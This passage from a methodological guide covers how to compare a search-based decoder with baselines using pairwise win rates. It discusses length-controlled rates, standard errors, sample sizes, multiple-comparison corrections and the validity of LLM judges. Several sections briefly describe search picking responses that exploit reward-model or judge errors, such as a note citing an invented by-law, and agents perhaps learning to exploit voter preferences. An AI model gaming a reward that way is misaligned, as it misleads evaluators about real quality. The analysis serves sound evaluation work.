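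Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much information is lost by comparing models only with one fixed opponent. They had five judge models compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They then checked how well each model would have served as the fixed opponent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the strongest model, o3, was the worst choice. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Using o3 as the opponent put 21 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full set of comparisons, compared with only five pairs when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model.

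Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing methods directly when there is a natural baseline or when there are no more than three methods. With three methods, such as search, best-of-N and a single sample, comparing every pair takes three judgements per prompt, the same as comparing each with a fourth method. Comparing every method with one fixed baseline makes more sense for a leaderboard with dozens of entries.

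### Circular preferences

In the ten-prompt example, the evaluator had a consistent ranking for each prompt. Groups of raters may not. Suppose three people rank three notes to the neighbour:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is circular, or non-transitive, so no note is the best. If B is the fixed opponent, A looks better than C because A beats B and C loses to B, but C beats A in a direct comparison.

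A single judge model can do the same if it weighs tone in one comparison and length in the next. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cases on AlpacaEval. They picked four sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the judge's three pairwise preferences were inconsistent. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share was between 4% and 8.5%, and highest for the three models closest in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% for all four sets. The preferences were inconsistent partly because the judges' choices depended on which response came first in the prompt, but GPT-4 Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even where the order made no difference.

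These inconsistencies mostly averaged out. Across 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no three whose overall win rates formed a circle when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair in both orders. But GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. A gap like this doesn't require any circular judgements, as the ten-prompt example shows, and chance could account for some of it, but it's as large as the differences that search experiments are often designed to detect. When each of the 20 models took a turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings.

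Two decoders of one model are probably closer in quality than most pairs of models in these experiments, which is another reason to compare the decoders directly.

### A win rate measures how often, not how much

The formula counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally, so a 60% win rate could mean that search made most notes slightly warmer or that it turned many bad notes into excellent ones.

Search could have a win rate above 50% and still do worse on average. Suppose the evaluator also rates the margin, with 1 for a slight preference and 2 for a clear one. Search wins slightly on six prompts and loses clearly on four. Its win rate is 60%, but its average margin is (6 × 1 − 4 × 2)/10, or −0.2. This could happen if search usually improves the wording but sometimes returns a response that exploits an error in the reward model.

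Arena-Hard's judge uses a five-point scale to separate clear preferences from slight ones, and Li and colleagues count large losses more heavily than small ones. But the weights are a choice, because nobody knows whether a clear preference should count as much as two slight ones or five, and different raters use the labels differently. The safest approach is to report the plain win rate along with the share of clear wins and clear losses.

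Net wins also help show how much a win rate matters. At 51%, search gives 51 better responses and 49 worse ones per 100 prompts, a net gain of two. At 55%, the net gain is ten. With enough prompts, a researcher can show that a 51% win rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but a user may not think the gain is worth paying for 16 times the computation.

### Adjusting for length

Search can win with padded responses if the reward model and the evaluator both score longer responses higher. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would have been if both responses had been equally long.

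Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. It has three terms:

P(method beats opponent) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to turn a difference in scores, z, into a probability.

- **Model term:** θ(method) − θ(opponent). This is the general advantage of one over the other, whatever the prompt or length.
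- **Length term:** φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of length differences). The coefficient φ says how strongly extra length goes with winning. The tanh function flattens out, so the first hundred extra words count for more than the next hundred.
- **Instruction term:** (ψ(method) − ψ(opponent)) × γ(instruction). Here γ measures how hard the instruction is for the opponent, and the ψ values let the method gain or lose more than usual on such instructions.

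To get the length-controlled win rate, set the length term to zero on every prompt, calculate the probabilities again, and average them.

Suppose that on one prompt the model term is 0.1, the instruction term is 0.2 and φ is 0.8. The searched note is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, so the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61. The three terms sum to 0.91, so the predicted probability of a win is logistic(0.91), or 71%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.3), or 57%. If the note were two standard deviations longer, the length term would rise only to 0.77.

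The difficulty values, γ, come from a joint regression over more than 120 models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate regression for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. A researcher comparing two decoders on new prompts doesn't have results from 120 models, and one verdict per prompt isn't enough to estimate each prompt's difficulty. The simplest solution is to leave out the instruction term.

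In 2024, Dubois and colleagues checked the adjustment by asking one model, GPT-4 Turbo, for more concise or more verbose answers. The opponent was the same model with its standard prompt:

| Request to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Standard prompt | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Answer with as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

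Adding one instruction moved the raw win rate by 41 points, far more than most search methods could plausibly gain over best-of-N, but moved the adjusted rate by only about 10. Across models, the adjustment also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement was marginal (p = 0.07).

The same leaderboard lists a system called Samba-CoE-v0.2 with and without best-of-16 reranking. The best-of-16 responses were about 7% longer, and their raw win rate was 27.0%, compared with 21.8% without reranking. After the length adjustment, the rates were 31.5% and 27.6%. The lead fell from 5.2 points to 3.9, which suggests that length explains some of the gain but not most of it.

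### What the adjustment can't separate

The regression estimates the effect of length from how wins vary with length differences across prompts, without anyone rewriting the responses to equal length. It doesn't measure whether the extra words were useful. Suppose two notes to a neighbour are each 30 words longer than the responses they're compared with, one because it says when the dog barks and offers a phone number, the other because it apologises three times. People may prefer the first for those details, but the length term is the same for both. If search often wins by adding useful detail, the adjustment will attribute part of its real advantage to length.

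Li and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of adjustment can overcorrect. They extended it to cover markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) as well as length, and tested it with Llama 3.1 70B on Arena-Hard. Asking the model for more detail raised its raw score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its adjusted score from 41.7 to 39.8. Asking for markdown barely changed the raw score, at 44.9, but lowered the adjusted score to 34.9. The markdown may have made the responses worse, and the judge's preference for formatting may have hidden this in the raw score. But the adjustment may also have subtracted more than the formatting had added.

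The judge's preference for longer responses may also partly reflect what people prefer. AlpacaEval's developers originally did not control for length because they had found similar biases in human raters. They changed their minds after seeing on the leaderboard that systems could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

The adjusted rate can also be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 outputs to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the opponent's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and gave 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a larger value, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

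A report should therefore give the raw and length-adjusted win rates, along with the average length of each method's responses. If search wins 58% raw and 57% adjusted, length doesn't explain its advantage. If the adjusted rate is instead 51%, most of the advantage went along with longer responses, and someone needs to read them to see whether the extra text was useful. A report can also include a baseline that returns the longest of N samples. If evaluators like that response as much as the searched one, the search may have done little more than find long text.

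### The standard error

A different set of prompts would have given a different win rate. The standard error estimates how far the measured rate typically falls from the rate over all the prompts that the researcher could have drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √(variance of the prompt scores / n)

In the first example, with five wins, two ties and three losses, the variance is 0.211. Dividing by 10 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.145, or 14.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the win rate, from about 32% to 88%. Ten prompts are too few for this approximation to be accurate, but the interval is much too wide to show that search is better. With 500 prompts and the same proportions, it would run from 56.2% to 63.8%.

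If every outcome is a win or a loss, the variance is close to p × (1 − p), where p is the win rate. Ties make the variance smaller because a score of ½ is never far from the average. Using p × (1 − p) when there are ties makes the interval slightly too wide.

### Paired differences

In a direct comparison, each score already compares the two methods, so the formula above is all that a researcher needs. With a fixed opponent, there are two win rates, and the question is whether the difference between them is real. Suppose search and best-of-N each face the same opponent on 500 prompts, with no ties:

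| | Best-of-N wins | Best-of-N loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search wins** | 238 | 62 | 300 |
| **Search loses** | 37 | 163 | 200 |
| **Total** | 275 | 225 | 500 |

Search wins 60% of its comparisons and best-of-N wins 55%. Their separate 95% intervals are 55.7% to 64.3% and 50.6% to 59.4%. The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude there is no clear difference.

This conclusion does not account for both methods having answered the same prompts. Many prompts are easy for both or hard for both, and that shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The paired calculation applies the standard error formula to the difference on each prompt, which is 1 on 62 prompts, −1 on 37 and 0 on the rest. This gives a lead of 5 points with a standard error of 2.0 and an interval from 1.1 to 8.9. If the two methods had answered different sets of prompts, the standard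 error would have been 3.1 and the interval would have included zero.

Miller notes that this reduces variance without new data. It works whenever the methods tend to do well on the same prompts, as two decoders of one model almost certainly do.

### Resampling prompts

There isn't a simple formula for every statistic. The length-controlled win rate, for instance, comes out of a regression. For these cases, the bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by imitating the choice of prompts:

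1. Draw n prompts at random from the n in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the win rate on this new set, including the regression if there is one.
3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times or more.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 1 has to draw whole prompts, each with all its judgements. Arena-Hard's judge sees each pair of responses twice, once in each order, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgements. If the judge always gives the same verdict in both orders, the second 500 add no information, and treating all 1,000 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. The same applies when several raters compare the same two notes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, keeping all paraphrased versions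 of each one together.

Prompts sometimes come in groups. Arena-Hard v0.1 has two prompts per topic, and a company's test set might include ten requests from the same customer. In these cases the bootstrap should draw whole groups instead of single prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored the grouping.

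A null test can show whether the intervals are wide enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference between them. A search experiment can do the same by running best-of-16 twice and comparing the two sets of responses, which should give a win rate close to 50%. If many repeats of the experiment give 95% intervals that miss 50% much more than one time in 20, the intervals are too narrow.

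### Repeated runs

Search methods that draw samples give a different response each time, so a single run per prompt includes two kinds of chance: which prompts the researcher picked, and which responses the methods happened to produce. Running both methods K times on every prompt and averaging the scores reduces only the second kind:

standard error = √((variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n)

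Suppose that search has its own probability of winning on each prompt, and that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the average variance within a prompt is 1/6. These are the numbers in Miller's own example, and they give:

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 4 | 1.58 |
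| 500 | Unlimited | 1.29 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.12 |

Running 2,000 prompts once each takes as much generation as running 500 prompts four times each, but gives a more precise estimate of the win rate. Even unlimited runs on the 500 prompts would be less precise. If new prompts are available, adding them is better than repeating runs on the same ones.

When prompts are scarce, the value of extra runs depends on how much results vary between runs on the same prompt, relative to how much they vary between prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on tests with correct answers. In paired comparisons, variation within questions was usually larger than variation between them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models typically had to reach 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing or averaging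 over runs. Either technique alone lowered this to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Wang's data don't include preference judgements, but two decoders of one model may well show the same pattern, since both use the same model's knowledge. If search had a 50% chance of winning on every prompt, four runs on 500 prompts would be as informative as one run on 2,000.

A repeated run has to repeat the whole search, because judging the same two responses again averages out only the judge's inconsistency. Greedy decoding gives the same response every time, so a comparison with it requires repeating only the search.

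Many papers repeat the test with three or more random seeds and report the standard deviation of the results. Wang points out that this leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, because every run uses the same ones. Three runs on 100 prompts might give win rates of 54.8%, 55.0% and 55.2%, which looks precise, but another 100 prompts might have given 48%.

Adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation due to the choice of judge, its instructions and its temperature, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains. If one judge gives search a win rate of 55% and another gives it 49%, a larger test will only measure that disagreement more precisely. The remedy is to repeat the evaluation with other reasonable choices and report the range of win rates.

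### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose that search truly wins 55% of the time. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this, using the usual 5% significance level. To count as significant, the measured win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above 50%. For the measured rate to clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true rate must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So the 5-point advantage has to equal 2.8 standard errors. If every outcome is a win or a loss, the variance is about 0.25, and:

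n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

Halving the advantage quadruples the number of prompts:

| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,178 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are just enough to detect a true win rate of 55%. The true rate would have to be about 56% to be detected with the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard v0.1, and about 66% with MT-Bench's 80 dialogues. If search beats best-of-N by only two or three points, a single run on any of these benchmarks will probably miss the difference.

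Ties can lower or raise the number of prompts needed, depending on whether the win rate includes them. Suppose evaluators see no difference on 40% of prompts. If search's overall win rate is 55%, counting each tie as half a win, the ties reduce the variance and 470 prompts are enough. But if search wins 55% of only the prompts without ties, its overall win rate is 53%, and the test needs 1,307 prompts.

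Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a lower figure of 617 informative prompts for a 55% win rate because they use a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. That is reasonable if the researcher chose the direction beforehand and would treat a loss the same as a tie. A prompt is uninformative if both models get the same verdict against the fixed opponent. With o3 as the opponent, only 45% of verdicts differ, so the requirement rises to 1,372 prompts, nearly twice the size of Arena-Hard v2. For an average opponent, using the strength of each preference as well as its direction reduces the requirement from 1,143 prompts to 930.

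A test that is too small can't show that two methods are equally good. If search wins 50% of comparisons against best-of-N, with an interval from 44% to 56%, it might still be clearly better or clearly worse. To claim that the two are equivalent, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would still be negligible, say three points either way, and then show that the whole interval lies between 47% and 53%.

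### Testing many settings

The 5% significance level applies to one comparison. Picking the best of several settings inflates the measured win rate, as in the earlier example of 20 settings on 805 prompts, and it also makes a false significant win more likely. If search has no real advantage over best-of-N, each setting has a 2.5% chance of such a win by luck alone. With independent results and no ties, the figures for 805 prompts are:

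| Settings tested | Chance of at least one significant win | Expected win rate of the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 12% | 52.0% |
| 20 | 40% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 92% | 54.4% |

Someone who sees only the best of 100 settings would probably see a significant win for a method with no advantage at all.

Testing the winning setting once on fresh prompts solves this problem. Otherwise, the researcher can make the threshold stricter. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Suppose a researcher compares search with three baselines and gets p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.01 passes, but 0.03 is above 0.025, so only one win counts. The method keeps the chance of any false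 win at 5% or less.

The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of announced wins that are false. It compares the same p-values with 0.05/3, 2 × 0.05/3 and 0.05, and all three pass. The method suits a first screening of many settings, where a later test will catch the mistakes. Holm's method is better for a final claim that search beats a particular baseline.

Either correction has to include every comparison the researcher ran, including those that varied the judge, the opponent or the evaluation instructions as well as those that varied the search. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects across all the pairs it tests so that nobody can pick out a favourable subset first. But no software can count comparisons that the researcher ran earlier and left out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation,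 and Benchmarking* cites a study of text labelling by language models, which found that someone could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt to suit their purpose.

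## When can a judge model stand in for human raters?

The intervals in the previous section assume that the evaluator's verdicts are correct, but a judge model may prefer different responses than people do. A judge can stand in for human raters if researchers have compared its verdicts with people's on the responses in the test and found that it rarely errs or that they can correct for its errors. Most published agreement figures come from other responses, so they are weaker evidence that a judge can replace human raters in this test.

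### Why agreement on ordinary responses can mislead

Search changes which responses the judge compares. Suppose 5% of the reference model's notes to the neighbour cite an invented by-law against barking. People dislike these notes, but the reward model and the judge both rank them above all others. The notes are otherwise equally good on average, and the judge agrees with people on 85% of the remaining pairs. Best-of-16 returns a note citing the by-law whenever its pool contains one, which happens 56% of the time.

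| | Two ordinary notes | Best-of-16 against one ordinary note |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which exactly one note cites the by-law | 9.5% | 55% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 77% | 38% |
| Best-of-16's win rate according to people | – | 25% |
| Best-of-16's win rate according to the judge | – | 75% |

The judge makes the same mistake in both columns. The mistake is rare among ordinary notes, so 77% agreement looks acceptable there, but search makes it common. Real errors are less consistent than this one, so the effect will usually be smaller.

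Agreement figures can also be too high because they pool responses to different prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so recognising which prompts had good responses in general raised the judge's overall correlation. Choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Comparing two decoders means comparing their responses to the same prompt, so the lower correlation is the relevant one.

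GPT-5 worked much better as a judge when it compared two responses directly than when it scored each one separately. It used only about 20 different scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs tied. When Landesberg asked it for direct comparisons on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and the share of the possible improvement it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among pairs it had scored equally, its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Two decoders of one model will probably produce many close pairs. The reference scores came with the dataset, so the experiment doesn't include new human votes.

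Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of human verdicts, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, because if both responses win equally often, chance agreement is 50% and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The 84.9% figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the judges may be bad at recognising ties. That would matter when comparing two decoders, which often produce equally good responses.

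A judge that does well on one kind of prompt may do badly on another. In the same tests, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is correct.

### Order, length and formatting

Many judge models favour the response in a particular position. Norman and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. If a researcher always put the searched response in Qwen's favoured position, it would win about 69% of comparisons even if search had no advantage. Running Qwen again wouldn't reveal the bias, because it gave nearly the same verdicts each time.

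An average position bias near zero can also hide inconsistency, since a judge may favour the first response on some pairs and the second on others. Swapping the two responses and counting contradictory verdicts detects both preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 31.4% of pairs on average, and the most consistent judge did so on 24.4%. Judges can be less consistent on long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

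These contradictions occur mostly on close pairs, according to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which used texts that teachers had compared for readability. It also found that a judge's rate of contradictions poorly predicted how well it ranked the texts overall. A judge with a high rate may therefore still be useful, but the rate suggests that it will struggle to compare two decoders of the same model.

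The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, worth half a win. This prevents position from creating a false win, but it can also understate a real advantage. If search should win 60% of the time and the judge's verdicts conflict on 40% of pairs regardless of quality, the measured win rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50%, or 56%.

Length seems to affect recent judges less than older ones. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for each of the 21 judges, although they tested only one set of instructions. But a judge that ignores length isn't necessarily a good substitute for people, who often prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the longer answer won 72% of human votes that weren't ties. Voters in the first round also favoured lists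 and bold text. In the second round, the estimated effect of length more than doubled and that of bold text disappeared, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

Length-controlled win rates adjust for length but not for other features a judge may favor, such as formatting. To test for a formatting bias, a researcher can rewrite some of the searched responses as plain paragraphs with the same content and count how many of the judge's verdicts change. It also helps to read a sample of the winning responses, because uninformative outputs have obtained high automatic win rates.

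### Errors that the judge shares with the scorer

Judges tend to overrate models that resemble them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if the judge would have given that answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, whatever their family, even after adjusting for accuracy.

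A judge's bias toward a model's style largely cancels when both decoders use the same reference model, because it raises the ratings of both responses. Similarity between the judge and the scorer is a more serious problem. Search selects responses that the scorer rates highly, so if the judge has the same preferences, its ratings will favor search over the baseline. They will also favor methods that select more strongly for the reward, so a comparison between search and best-of-N can also be biased.

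The judge and the scorer may share preferences because they learned from the same comparisons, because they started from the same language model, or because a model from the judge's family labelled the scorer's training data, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a related effect by training student models on text from a generator related to the judge, then scoring how much the judge favoured those students. The average score was 19.3% when the generator was derived from the judge and the students had the same instructions, 8.9% when the generator and judge were from the same model series, and 2.8% when they were from different series. Those experiments used training instead of search, but a reward model trained on a judge's labels could similarly pass on the judge's preferences. Choosing a judge from a different developer therefore seems likely to help, but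 doesn't guarantee independence.

A panel of judge models protects against error less than its size suggests. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.2, ten judges provide as much information as about 3.6 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that shared errors change evaluations' conclusions, and that more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its data couldn't show whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or disagreement among the human raters.

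### Correcting a win rate for judge error

If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct its win rate. The correction needs two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the searched response, among those where people prefer it.
- **Specificity** is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the baseline's response, among those where people prefer that one.

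The judge's verdicts for search come from two sources, pairs that it gets right and pairs where people preferred the baseline:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

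If a judge prefers search on 60% of pairs, the rate at which people prefer it depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If both are 0.80, the human rate is 0.40/0.60, or 66.7%. If sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.65, it is 0.25/0.50, or 50%, and search has no advantage. The first judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the second on 75%, so overall agreement gives little indication that the second judge's preference for search is false.

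The formula applies to pairs where there is a preference. Lee and colleagues also describe an extension to more than two verdicts, which a test with many ties would need.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates to move the threshold of a hypothesis test. With the second judge, a method that people prefer exactly half the time gets an observed rate of 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 60%, so a researcher would need to show an observed rate above 60% rather than 50%.

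### Why the rates must come from the methods being compared

A researcher can't detect the second judge's problem by testing it on ordinary responses. In a pair of random samples from one model, neither response came from search, so the researcher has to assign the "searched" label arbitrarily. With random labels and random order, sensitivity and specificity are equal apart from chance. Suppose a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80 on ordinary pairs, but 0.85 and 0.65 on pairs with a searched response. Correcting its observed 60% with the ordinary rates would give 66.7%, which is even further from the true value of 50%.

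The judge's error rates can also change with N. A larger N finds more responses that exploit the scorer's errors, so rates measured at N = 16 may not hold at N = 256. The rates may differ between easy and hard prompts too. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the judge's two error rates are the same in the pairs used to check the judge and the pairs used for the test, though it allows the true win rate to differ. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary from item to item for future work.

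### The uncertainty in the correction

The two rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over to the corrected win rate. Lee and colleagues give this approximation:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n test pairs, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. People have also rated m₁ pairs on which they preferred search and m₀ on which they preferred the baseline. With 800 test pairs and another 200 rated by people, the results are:

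| | Win rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 60.0% | 1.7 | 56.6% to 63.4% |
| Corrected, both rates 0.80 | 66.7% | 5.5 | 55.8% to 77.5% |
| Corrected, rates 0.85 and 0.65 | 50.0% | 6.9 | 36.5% to 63.5% |

The narrow uncorrected interval misses both of the possible true rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found the same problem in practice when it estimated win rates for three pairs of models. Where the judge's bias was substantial, uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value, while corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested their correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena and removed most of the bias for all six models, but the 95% intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide, which is far too wide to detect a typical difference between two decoders.

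The human ratings might be more useful on their own than for correcting the judge. If the true win rate is 66.7%, 200 human verdicts on random test pairs give a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 5.5 for the corrected estimate. Even with unlimited test pairs, if the judge's error rates are equal and the true win rate is near 50%, the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human ratings only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

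A second method, the difference estimator, combines both kinds of verdict. People rate a random subset of the test pairs, and the researcher adjusts the judge's overall win rate by the gap between people and judge on that subset:

estimate = judge's rate on all pairs + (people's rate on the subset − judge's rate on the subset)

Suppose the judge prefers search on 60% of all pairs and on 61% of a subset that people also rated, while people prefer it on 52% of that subset. The judge favors search by 9 points more than people do, so the estimate of people's preference across all pairs is 60% minus 9 points, or 51%. The subset has to be random, but the judge's error rates don't have to be constant. With 800 pairs, 200 of them rated by people, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 3.2 points, hardly better than with the human ratings alone. A judge that is right 95%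 of the time would reduce it to 2.2 points, as good as about 480 human ratings. A mediocre judge is still useful for a first screening of many settings, but people should provide most of the evidence for the final comparison.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that human errors affect the correction too. If a judge and a careless rater are each right on 90% of pairs and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 82%, so the judge looks less accurate than it is. Its accuracy is overstated if both favor the same confident tone.

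### What RSI Arena shows about judges

RSI Arena provides some of the most recent evidence on how well judge models' verdicts match human preferences. In a study that ran until October 2026, ten AI agents, each powered by a different frontier model, trained their own assistants from the same Nvidia base model. Huang, Wang and colleagues then asked people at a conference in San Francisco and online to compare the assistants. Participants wrote a question or drew one from a bank, read two answers side by side, and voted for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". They saw the models' names only after voting.

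The researchers discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. They also included some pairs with one off-topic answer as an attention check, which voters passed 100 out of 102 times. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed the checks. The ratings use the 795 votes from comparisons without web search.

Human raters ranked the ten models in an order similar to their order on two benchmarks that use a judge model. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard v2, compared with 0.10 for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could be due to chance.

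Judges can put trained models in roughly the order that people would, but these models differed far more than two decoders usually do. The highest- and lowest-rated of the ten assistants were 365 rating points apart, so people would choose the higher-rated one about 89% of the time. A decoder that wins 55% of comparisons would be only 35 points ahead. The 95% intervals for the style-adjusted ratings typically extended about 50 points either side, so even the human votes couldn't reliably detect a gap that small.

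The high correlations may also partly reflect tastes in style that the judge and the voters share. They are based on ratings that weren't adjusted for length and formatting, and the median length of a model's answers alone correlated at 0.78 with those ratings. The question bank came mostly from WildChat, which also supplied WildBench's prompts, so WildBench had an advantage over benchmarks with less similar questions. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show how often the judge and the voters would agree on the same pair of answers.

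A second round tested the assistants after the agents had used the first round's votes to improve them. WildBench's correlation with the human ratings fell to 0.79. A drop would be expected if the agents had learned to exploit particular preferences, but with ten models it could easily be chance. One agent used a reward model to choose among versions of its assistant. By the agent's own measurement, that reward model agreed with the votes about as well as answer length did, so a search method guided by it might have found little more than long answers.

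### Designing the human study

A human comparison of two decoders should hide which method produced each response. Removing the labels may not be enough, because a critique-and-revision method might begin its final draft with "Here is the improved version". The researcher should decide how to remove such phrases before seeing any votes, and should report the rule, since users would see the phrases in practice.

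The study should randomise which response appears on the left, separately for each rater and pair, because people can favour one side too. Raters need a tie option, or they will have to invent a preference between two equally good notes. A separate "both are bad" option, like the one in RSI Arena, shows how often search and the method it is compared with both produced a bad response. Huang, Wang and colleagues counted a "both are bad" vote as half a win when calculating the win rate, the same as a tie.

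Raters must be able to judge the responses. Almost anyone can compare two versions of a note to a neighbour, but comparing two programs takes someone who can read or run them, and comparing medical answers takes a clinician. People who write their own prompts, as many did in RSI Arena, know what they wanted, but the prompts then depend on who took part.

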